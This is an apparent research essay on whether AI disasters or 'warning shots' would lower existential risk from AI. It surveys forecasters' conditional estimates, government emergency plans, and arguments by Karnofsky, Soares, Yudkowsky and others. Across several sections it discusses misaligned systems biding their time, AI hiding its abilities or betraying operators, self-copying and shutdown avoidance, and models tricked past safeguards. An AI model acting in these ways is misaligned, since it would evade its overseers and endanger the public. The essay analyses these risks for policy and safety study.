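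A large disaster could add to the danger if, as Kokotajlo suspected, some misaligned systems were waiting for a better chance. Carlsmith writes that their chances might improve once other AI systems had badly disrupted society. In that case, the disaster would raise the risk just as governments were trying to reduce it.

Carlsmith concludes that correction could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but it would probably have to change at least one of the conditions that caused the failures. Researchers might find a reliable and affordable way to align powerful systems, or governments might weaken the incentive to release unsafe ones. He thinks correction is less likely to work if AI abilities grow very quickly, because people would have less time to learn from each failure. A safe method that is slow or expensive also puts careful developers at a disadvantage unless everyone has to use it,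 and a disaster could make such a requirement politically possible.

### Karnofsky on success with a poor response

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, is more hopeful about what a flawed response could achieve. In *Success without dignity*, he thinks humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI even if the groups working on existential risk from misaligned AI stop growing and make no surprising discoveries.

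Karnofsky starts from the possibility that developers manage to build safe AI systems of roughly human ability, partly through luck. The remaining danger is that someone will build an unsafe system, either a more advanced one or a careless copy. One of the solutions he describes is a "decisive demonstration of danger", which AI systems would help to produce and then use in a campaign to persuade policymakers. Governments could respond with safety standards and monitoring. If a government or group of countries had a large lead in AI, it might be able to force the rest of the world to comply.

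Researchers might produce a demonstration like this in a laboratory, without hurting anyone, by showing that a system with an excellent record would betray its operators if it could succeed. Karnofsky's argument is therefore about how people respond to convincing evidence, and an AI disaster is only one possible source of it. More people would probably hear about a disaster than about a laboratory result, but investigators might struggle to work out what had happened, whereas researchers could repeat an experiment and let sceptics inspect it.

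Karnofsky also thinks the response could be very bad and still work. He expects companies to have reckless staff and regulators to write standards that companies can game. But a bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria, and he points out that many successful human efforts look messy up close. On this view, a hurried law passed after a disaster could be worth having even if experts found many faults in it.

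His scenario depends on safe systems greatly outnumbering dangerous ones, and it may leave little time to respond. He cites an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson which implies that AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in only months. AI researchers could do a great deal of work in that time, but few legislatures could design a monitoring system and get it running. Governments could move much faster if they had agreed on the design in advance.

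### What governments have prepared

China was the first country to make explicit national preparations for AI incidents, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy institute's commentary site. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that China can build on an emergency system from the early 2000s, which already assigns responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly. A Chinese AI safety framework calls for guidelines on catastrophic risks and covers loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its makers' control and gathers resources to copy itself and gain power.

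In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed emergency powers for a future AI bill. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the government. TIME reported a London think tank's warning that the government lacked the powers it would need if AI helped terrorists or disrupted critical infrastructure.

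A power to direct a company's actions could include ordering it to stop training a model, depending on how Parliament worded it. A power to restrict access would not be enough to stop training, because the company could keep training a model that outsiders could not use. A power to demand information would still be useful after the emergency, because investigators would need the developer's records to find out why a system failed. Whether the public accepted that AI was responsible might depend on their findings.

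CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan did not specify who would have the authority to do what. CNAS wants the government to get better at detecting AI risks, adapting policy to them and containing serious incidents. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* warns that "reporting is not response", since no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The group adds that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, so officials could struggle to enforce an order to halt training.

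In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend detailed emergency procedures for cases where people lose control of an autonomous AI system. Some very basic questions are still unanswered. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public if false messages were flooding social media.

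Most of these plans are designed to contain an emergency rather than lower the long-run risk. A government could cut off access to a dangerous model within an hour and restore it a week later without changing how companies build AI. The plans would still make a lasting response more likely. Officials who had practised for an AI emergency would know which powers they lacked, and draft powers that a parliament ignores today would be ready when a policy window opened.

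### Why this is no reason to want a disaster

Someone who expects a disaster to do some good may worry less about preventing one. The man in the earlier example quit smoking after a heart attack, but he could have quit before it. Governments can likewise pass testing laws and prepare emergency powers before a disaster. The people killed in one would have had no say in whether better laws justified their deaths.

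Nobody can choose the size of a disaster either. The safeguards that stop an AI system from killing thousands of people may be the same ones that stop it from killing everyone, so weakening them to allow a useful accident could also make an existential catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky says of his hopeful scenario, "This is not meant to make anyone relax!" He thinks AI could still turn out well or badly, and that extra effort is most valuable when the outcome is uncertain.

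## The view that a disaster would change little or provoke the wrong response

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, used COVID-19 to predict how governments would respond to a warning shot from AI in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists still cannot rule out that it began with a laboratory leak. In early 2021, Soares had advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat the pandemic as practice for AI. He argued that if they could not get governments to act sensibly on biological risks just after a pandemic, they would not manage it with AI.

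Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more contagious or more deadly to study them. He thought a worldwide ban should be fairly easy, because governments fund much of the work and few people have a stake in it. AI companies have far more money at stake, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow. Yet by October 2022, Soares thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" on the easier problem. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that scientific advances may have made a laboratory leak more likely since then.

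Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. He suggested there might still be a 10% chance of sensible government action on AI. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post listed other threats that governments had acted on firmly, including terrorism after September 11, the Y2K bug, asteroids, and the poorly guarded weapons of the former Soviet Union. Another commenter defended Soares, arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so anyone relying on governments should first show that campaigners can make a government perform better than it ever has.

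The two sides disagree partly about how much to infer from a single failure. Suppose someone gives governments a 20% chance of responding well to an AI disaster. She thinks governments that would respond well still had a 60% chance of failing on COVID-19, while governments that would not had a 90% chance. The COVID-19 failure should then lower her estimate to about 14%. To become as pessimistic as Soares, she would have to believe that governments could rarely respond well to an AI disaster without also responding well to pandemics.

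Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers found good substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons fit this conclusion less well, because many countries have had reasons to want them but few have built them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and had great influence over smaller states. AI is far more profitable than any of these technologies, so a ban would meet more resistance.

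Governments may have failed to act on laboratory safety simply because they didn't see COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories. Fabian Schimpf pointed out that the official account traced the virus to animals. If so, COVID-19 is an example of failed attribution, and weaker evidence that officials ignore dangers they recognise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, expected the same problem with AI, where people could explain a disaster away by saying, for instance, that the company's chief executive was evil.

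### Two estimates of how much a warning shot would help

In a comment on Soares's post, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would lead to a good future, assuming that catastrophe would happen without them. He gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens, and a 50% chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for responding to it. He then gave a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan is enough to avert the catastrophe.

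0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Lifland called his numbers very rough, and thought 0.66% was quite high for something that could make a difference to AI risk. The first three factors multiply to 13%, so the last one lowers his estimate more than the other three combined. He thought even a good plan, fully carried out, would usually fail.

In the same discussion, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot lower, at below 10%, but thought one would help far more. He gave an 80% chance that it would lead people to spend more on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and to develop AI more cautiously. If it did, he gave a 70% chance that this would be enough. His estimates together give a 56% chance of success once a warning shot has happened, compared with 0.9% from Lifland's.

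They were answering somewhat different questions. Lifland considered only futures that would otherwise end in catastrophe, while Larsen's 70% seems to include futures in which alignment turns out to be easy. They also had different people in mind. Larsen agreed with Soares about governments but thought AI researchers would be easier to persuade. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah also hoped mainly for a change in how AI companies behave. Habryka was sceptical of Larsen's 80% and offered to bet on it.

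Neither calculation allows for a response that increases the risk. In the earlier example with two worlds, if the response increased the remaining risk by a fifth, the forecaster's estimate after a disaster would be 40% rather than 33%.

### Disasters caused by weaker AI systems

In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on its website, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not clumsily attempt a takeover and leave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and people might not connect the disaster with superintelligence.

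If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, AI companies might respond by arguing for more capable AI. They might say that the real danger had always been bad people, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

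The companies would have a point, because the model would only have obeyed its user. The public could reasonably still doubt that AI systems pursue goals of their own. Soares and Yudkowsky think that if people stopped the race to superintelligence in response, it would probably be because they had already started to worry about it.

They also doubt that AI developers could learn enough from a disaster. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and correct the design. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers generally retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. So even a government that took an AI disaster seriously might not know what changes to require of developers.

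A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* is more hopeful, arguing that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers real failures to study and, ideally, reproduce under controlled conditions. The commenter thinks safety research can achieve only so much without them. This seems right for failures with a visible cause, such as a missing permission check. It is less convincing for a system that deceived its developers, unless researchers become much better at understanding a model's internal workings.

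### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets eight conditions for a useful warning shot, including surprise and attribution. The paper favours an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and it counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against the risk from superintelligence. The table summarises its reasoning about two kinds of disaster.

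| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible | Yes, since AI can already help more people develop pathogens | Yes, since attackers already use AI |
| Timely: it leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful if the pandemic is severe | Probably, since such attacks already happen |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
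| Sudden: the effects arrive over a short time | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may worsen gradually |
| Unexpected: it surprises the people who need to act | Yes | Only if the damage or the AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI: people accept that AI was involved | Unlikely | Fairly likely |
| Backlash: it turns people against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the disruption continues |
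| Response available: a well-formed policy is ready | Not graded | Not graded |

A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but people might never learn that AI had contributed to it. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus designed with AI might show no sign of AI's involvement. The best evidence might be the attacker's conversations with an AI model. But a company may keep those records only if its filters flag them as dangerous, and filters too weak to stop the attacker may also have missed the conversations. A company that did find evidence might prefer to hide it. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, or avoid models that a company monitors.

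An international plan for AI incidents could also fail if officials didn't recognize that AI was involved. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes first checking whether AI was a causal factor. If it was, a few especially dangerous events, such as AI help with biological weapons or a developer's loss of control over a system, would trigger escalation before anyone had confirmed harm. This could save time if a company caught an attacker early, but an outbreak that officials believed was natural would not trigger the procedure.

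People can also misattribute a disaster when no human attacker is involved. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines that kills several thousand patients because it decides that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the next such event worries people less because they have heard of one before.

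In Elmore's example, confusion about the cause would weaken both effects of the disaster. Experts who believed the faulty-update explanation would have little reason to change their estimates of AI risk, and politicians would have little reason to regulate AI. If the truth came out a year later, the experts could still correct their estimates, but the policy window might have closed.

A cyberattack would be easier to attribute to AI. Investigators might see that attackers were changing their code faster than people could. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an operation automatically. But people already expect cyberattacks, and if the attacks became slightly worse every month, there might never be a moment when everyone noticed.

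The public's reaction would also depend on how much an attack disrupted daily life. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, and the shortages led to queues and panic buying. A 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity companies was more sophisticated and cut off power to about 230,000 people, but the outage lasted only a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it.

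The paper presents backlash as the most doubtful effect of both kinds of disaster. A new pandemic would give governments an excellent reason to use AI to monitor diseases and develop treatments. After the misuse of Claude Code, Anthropic argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence. According to the paper, this argument could become unconvincing if attacks kept causing serious disruption despite AI defences.

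These grades are judgements, and the paper does not test them against past disasters. A researcher could grade many past accidents before looking up how governments responded, then check whether those that met more of the conditions led to more reform. Ozone depletion might not fit the framework, because it was gradual and invisible but governments still banned CFCs. Good substitutes may have mattered more than suddenness, and the framework has no condition for how hard a technology is to give up.

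A long list of conditions can also make success look less likely than it is. If an event that has already happened had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven conditions, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all. But the conditions are related, since a very deadly disaster would probably be more surprising, leave a stronger impression and lead to a more thorough investigation. It might also bring reform without meeting every condition.

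The requirement for backlash reflects the paper's own policy of stopping AI development. Someone who thinks stricter testing would be enough could consider a disaster useful even if the public stayed enthusiastic about AI. The paper also leaves the availability of a response out of its grades, because that depends little on the type of disaster. The omission matters because, on Kingdon's account of policy windows, change often depends on having a proposal ready.

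### How a response could make things worse

After an AI disaster, people may blame whoever used the AI and pay little attention to whoever developed it. If a hostile state used AI to attack a power grid during a war, people would mostly be angry at that state. If police robots injured protesters, people might blame the police force and the robots' manufacturer. They could be right, but punishing these groups would not affect the development of more dangerous systems.

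Governments may also write rules that cover only the last accident. After deaths like those in Elmore's example, a sensible law might require a nurse to approve any change to a life-support machine. It would protect patients but would not affect an AI system that manages a power grid, or one that hides its goals from its developers. Hospitals that depended heavily on AI would probably prefer a narrow rule like this, because switching the system off could endanger other patients.

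A frightening demonstration of what AI can do may make governments want more of it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the United States responded by spending more on science. The National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled by 1959, according to *Warning shots*, an essay on the EA Forum. A commenter on Soares's post gave the example of Western governments hurrying to build nuclear weapons after the physicist Leo Szilard, with Albert Einstein's help, convinced them that such weapons were possible.

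Neither example was an accident, so both are better evidence about displays of power than about disasters. A military disaster involving AI could also be a display of power. If a small group of AI-controlled drones got out of control and destroyed a well-defended base, some governments might conclude that such drones are too dangerous to use, while others might conclude that they urgently need their own.

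Even a law meant to slow AI development could speed up the most dangerous part of it. The countries with the strictest rules might also have the most careful companies, and less careful companies elsewhere would then catch up. Another commenter on Soares's post warned against a popular proposal to break up large technology companies, because a single company with a large lead could spend more time on safety, while several smaller ones would be under pressure to beat each other.

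Beckstead worried that a disaster could wreck institutions, but even a smaller one could leave them too busy to regulate AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a severe pandemic might burden society much more than it slowed AI development. Data centres could keep running while governments spent two years dealing with hospitals, schools and unemployment. If AI were advancing quickly, those two years could be most of the time left to regulate it.

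Some people mainly fear too much regulation. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million and expects the public to overreact to AI risk. They note that people seem to dislike deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers, which could delay cars that would save lives. If the risk is that low, a strict response to an AI disaster could do considerable harm and prevent almost none. People with very different estimates of the risk would therefore disagree about which responses were wrong.

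### What a flawed response could still achieve

Several disasters or near misses might together produce a good response even if one alone could not. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* acknowledges that effective rules might come in many steps. If each event independently had a 21% chance of leading to a good response, five events would have a 69% chance of producing at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same excuses could work every time and people could get used to bad news. But an early event could also make a later one easier to learn from. For example, a government might make AI companies keep better records after an attack that nobody could trace.

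Experience with biological risks gives only weak support to this hope. James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem examined 21 biosecurity events in a short hackathon paper and found that people usually recognised the warnings but rarely turned them into binding rules. The paper concerns near misses, so it is weaker evidence about disasters that kill many people.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more optimistic about what a disaster would lead to. It argues that lasting systems of international rules seldom come from foresight and more often follow a serious failure, as new banking rules followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. But its main examples are crises that did lead to new rules, so they cannot show how often a crisis leads to none. Chatham House also attributes part of the success after the financial crisis to regulators and laws that already existed. Governments have far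 fewer such regulators and laws for AI.

A misdirected response could still give governments useful powers. Suppose legislators responded to a terrorist attack by passing a law that let inspectors see what the largest data centres were doing. The law would be meant to catch terrorists, but a later government could use it to find and stop a dangerous training run. For similar reasons, Lifland thought a warning shot need not closely resemble the danger that worries experts most, as long as they have a plan for using it.

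*Will there be warning shots?* notes that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some American officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Soares and Yudkowsky think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough people in governments were prepared. Officials who wanted to build it faster could also use the disaster to justify their plans.

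## What forecasters say they would believe after a disaster

The three views differ on how much a disaster would reveal, whether people would stay concerned, and whether their response would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe or only the risk of a similar accident. Nobody can observe how much a disaster would reveal until one happens, but researchers can ask forecasters what they would believe afterwards, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done in two studies.

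*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023. In a forecasting tournament the institute had held the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Neither side had persuaded the other, so the researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why.

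Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

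Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The initial median estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics.

The participants then looked for events before 2030 that might change these estimates. For each event, they estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers used those answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, with the same weighted average as in the example with two worlds. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. The table gives the median answers to some of these questions.

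| Supposed event | Time spent | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large AI disaster | 10 minutes | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Two escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two escalating disasters | 1 hour | 17% | 23% | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 25% | 23% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
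| US adopts at least five of 12 proposed AI policies | 1 hour | 18% | 28% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10 minutes | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Enforced international pause of six months | 10 minutes | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 15% of Americans call AI the most important problem | 10 minutes | 25% | 21% | 0.13% | 0.12% |

### Opposite answers about the same disasters

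In the "escalating warning shots" question, participants had to suppose that AI had caused two events by 2030. The first kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second follows within three years and kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage, again within three days. Either event can qualify on damage alone, without any deaths.

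When the concerned group spent ten minutes on this question, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 37% if the two disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the one-hour version, it was 17% if they happened and still 23% if they didn't. So the disasters made the concerned group much more worried in the ten-minute version but slightly less worried in the one-hour version, while the sceptics became more worried in both.

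The change in wording does not explain this well. The one-hour version described the same two events, but in May the researchers clarified that damage meant economic harm, not a fall in a company's market value. They also specified that AI must have acted autonomously or that the harm must have been impossible without major advances in AI. A terrorist's AI-designed biological weapon would count, but the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not.

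These clarifications ruled out some of the least alarming ways for the events to happen. That may be one reason why the sceptics' estimate rose to 1.30% instead of 0.32%, but it should have made the concerned group more worried too. Perhaps the concerned group thought that people would respond more firmly to a disaster that AI had clearly caused, though the clarifications didn't cover how people would respond.

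Reflection is a more plausible explanation. The evidence effect comes to mind at once, because a disaster obviously shows that AI can do great harm, but it takes longer to work out how governments and companies would respond. Staff at the institute later said that the concerned participants lowered their estimates mostly because they expected a disaster to make people take the risk more seriously.

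But the reversal could also have come from a change in who answered. Of the eleven concerned participants, eight answered the ten-minute version, and six of them said they would become more worried. Seven answered the one-hour version, and four of them said they would become less worried. At least four people answered both, so up to three of the seven could have been new. If all three expected to become less worried, these totals could arise without anyone switching from more worried to less worried.

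With so few people, the median is also unreliable. In the one-hour version, one concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe after the disasters at 90% and another at 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues say the median may not be very helpful here, and that the differences make them doubt how robust any single forecast is. The fall to 17% is therefore only weak evidence that the response to a disaster would outweigh what the disaster revealed about the risk.

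The question also assumes that people responded badly at first, because a second, larger disaster follows within three years. Another question avoids this problem by describing a single disaster. Participants had to suppose that AI had caused more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Seven of the eight concerned participants who answered expected to become more worried. However, they had only ten minutes, and there was no one-hour version to show whether more reflection would have changed their answers.

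### Why sceptics would become more worried

The median sceptic gave two escalating disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, but they would raise her estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe thirteenfold. Sceptics had argued that AI was unlikely to do great harm so soon, and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two disasters would prove both claims wrong.

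This fits the view that people who distrust long theoretical arguments have the most to learn from a disaster. In the study, sceptics were rarely persuaded by theory but would change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. However, the increase was large only in relative terms, and an estimate of 1.3% is still far below the concerned group's 17%.

Even so, a disaster could bring the two groups much closer. The concerned group's median estimate was more than 200 times the sceptics' without the two disasters, but 13 times the sceptics' with them, in the one-hour answers. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.3% may support many of the same precautions as someone who puts it at 17%.

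Eight of the eleven sceptics said they would become more worried in the one-hour version, two said they would become less worried, and one said they would not change. One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, compared people to an immune system that reacts when AI does something bad, so a bad event alone would not raise his estimate. Riley, a concerned participant, was less hopeful and wrote that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

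A test result that harmed nobody could raise sceptics' risk estimates almost as much as the two disasters. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants supposed that METR or a similar group had concluded by 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic would then put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, ten times the earlier estimate. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's hope that a convincing demonstration could have much of the same effect as a disaster.

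The same test result would make eight members of the concerned group more worried and three less worried. Ume, one of the three, would lower an estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a capable system with bad goals would probably hide its abilities, so a system that openly displayed them was more likely to be safe.

Ume's answer shows that a bad event can itself be evidence of safety, depending on how someone expects a dangerous AI to behave, so a forecaster may lower their estimate afterward without having faith in governments. Riley thought the test result would make a good policy response more likely but would also suggest that dangerous AI was closer, and did not know which effect would be larger.

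### Regulation, a pause and the news of 2023

The concerned group expected some government actions to matter a great deal. Their median estimate would be 9% if international agreements had stopped research on more capable AI for at least six months, and 22% if they had not. Another question was based on 12 ideas for US policy by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The group's estimate would be 18% if the US government had adopted at least five of them by the end of 2030, and 28% if it had not.

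A law that only required companies to test AI systems before deployment would leave the estimate at 21%. The concerned group gave such a law an 80% chance by 2030, but gave the pause only 5%. They therefore thought that one of the most likely government responses would not reduce long-run risk, and that one that might reduce it a lot probably would not happen.

These estimates are conditional, so they do not isolate the effect of a law or a pause. The researchers concluded from participants' explanations that most had considered everything the event would imply about the world. An enforced six-month pause would show that rival governments could cooperate on AI, which would be good news even if the pause itself achieved little. A new law might be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act, in which case the law could be more useful than the estimate suggests.

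Public concern alone did not reassure the concerned group. Their median estimate was 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030, and 21% otherwise. A likely reason is that so many people would name AI only if something had already gone badly wrong. The sceptics' estimates hardly changed with any of these events.

Participants were also reacting to real news while the study was under way. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the public and regulators were beginning to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study and none raised theirs, so the group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six gave the reaction to AI as their reason:

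- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and many leading figures had signed a statement about AI risk. This participant now thought that coordination, or a slowdown in research, was more likely.
- Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.
- The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, and now expected at least the European Union and the United States to adopt some that would meaningfully reduce the risk.

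No disaster had prompted any of this. People who already worry about AI can evidently become less worried when they see others starting to act, and a new product may be enough to start that process. Three people are too few to generalise from, but they were explaining an actual change of mind, which is rare in this kind of research.

The same changes raise doubts about the hypothetical answers. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often expected particular policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet a few lowered those estimates substantially when policymakers paid more attention. The two findings may be compatible, since a general change in attitude could matter more than any single law. But they could also mean that people are bad at predicting how news will affect them, in which case they could easily misjudge how they would react to 10,000 deaths.

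### How informative a disaster would be

An event that would greatly change someone's estimate can still be a poor indicator to watch for if it will probably never happen. The researchers therefore calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to tell them about the final outcome. The calculation covers both possible answers and weights each by how likely the person thinks it is. It uses a logarithmic scale, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a change from 15% to 18%.

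Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning which happens would give her about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will occur. The concerned group's best questions about the years before 2030 are similarly informative.

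In the one-hour version, the two escalating disasters scored 0.22% for the median concerned participant and 0.01% for the median sceptic. The question about METR's tests scored 1.35% for the median concerned participant and 0.90% for the median sceptic. The sceptics' scores differed this much even though either event would raise their median estimate to 1% or slightly more. They thought the test result was about four times as likely as the disasters, though still improbable. Individual answers varied widely.

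A low score means that waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a slow way to learn about the risk, though it doesn't mean that people could ignore a disaster if one happened. Most forecasters expected to reach 2030 without either of the two disasters, and their estimates would then barely change. They could learn more from good tests, without anyone having to be hurt.

Each group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in that case, but would move it to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes as a sign that convincing new evidence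 had appeared.

This could limit how much a disaster would bring the groups' views closer together. Each group might wait to hear from its own experts before deciding what the disaster showed. If those experts disagreed about its cause, the groups could read the same investigation and draw different conclusions. The answers in the table may not reflect this problem, because participants had to assume that AI had caused the damage. After a real disaster, they might spend months arguing about whether AI had caused it.

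### A loss of rights and a million deaths

The larger estimates that puzzled a reader in 2024 came from the institute's other study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts on them, while small groups of experts answered different sets. The forecasts in this study were about extinction rather than the broader category of existential catastrophe.

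The researchers compared answers using relative risk, which is a person's estimate given the event divided by their estimate before it. A figure above 1 means the event would raise their estimate. For the "administrative disempowerment" event, in which AI systems shut people out of bank accounts, elections and the like, the average for five experts was 1.9. Multiplying the expert group's average estimate of 17% by 1.9 gives about 32%.

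This event would also occur if, for three months, AI systems restricted the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents or limited internet access for more than 10% of the population. Such restrictions would suggest that institutions had handed a great deal of authority to AI and could not easily take it back. They might also weaken the courts and elections that people would need in order to respond. Experts could therefore find them more worrying than a deadly accident that left those institutions intact.

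For the superforecasters, the average relative risk was 13.4, but one person's answer accounts for most of that, so the figure is not a good guide to how a typical superforecaster would react. A forecaster who starts with a tiny estimate can greatly raise an average of ratios. For example, if seven forecasters multiplied their estimates by 1.5 and the eighth raised theirs from 0.01% to 0.97%, the average would be 13.4, even though the eighth would still think extinction very unlikely.

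Another question was about an AI disaster that kills a million people and is followed by an ineffective response. The superforecasters' average relative risk was 23.2. This figure cannot show the net effect of a disaster, because the question excludes every future in which the deaths lead to useful precautions. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a disaster should make people much more worried.

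Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1%. After a million deaths, she would raise it to 5% if the response were ineffective and lower it to 0.5% if the response were effective. Her overall estimate after the deaths depends on how likely she thinks each response is:

Ineffective response has a 40% chance: 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 0.5% = 2.3%

Ineffective response has a 10% chance: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%

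The disaster more than doubles her estimate in the first case and slightly lowers it in the second, but her answer to the superforecasters' question would be 5% in both. To find the net effect, the researchers would also have needed to ask for estimates assuming an effective response, and for the chance of each response.

The question about a million deaths was still the most informative of the kinds the institute compared. Its average value of information for superforecasters was 6.34% of the maximum, and administrative disempowerment came second with 3.55%. One reason may be that it combines both things sceptics doubt: that AI will do enormous harm and that society will fail to deal with it.

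### Questions on public forecasting platforms

McCaslin and colleagues also looked at the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. The best scored only 0.28%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Of the platform questions, 7% were about harm from AI, compared with 20% of the interview questions. People on such platforms often choose questions because the events are interesting in themselves, so a popular question is not necessarily a good indicator of long-run risk.

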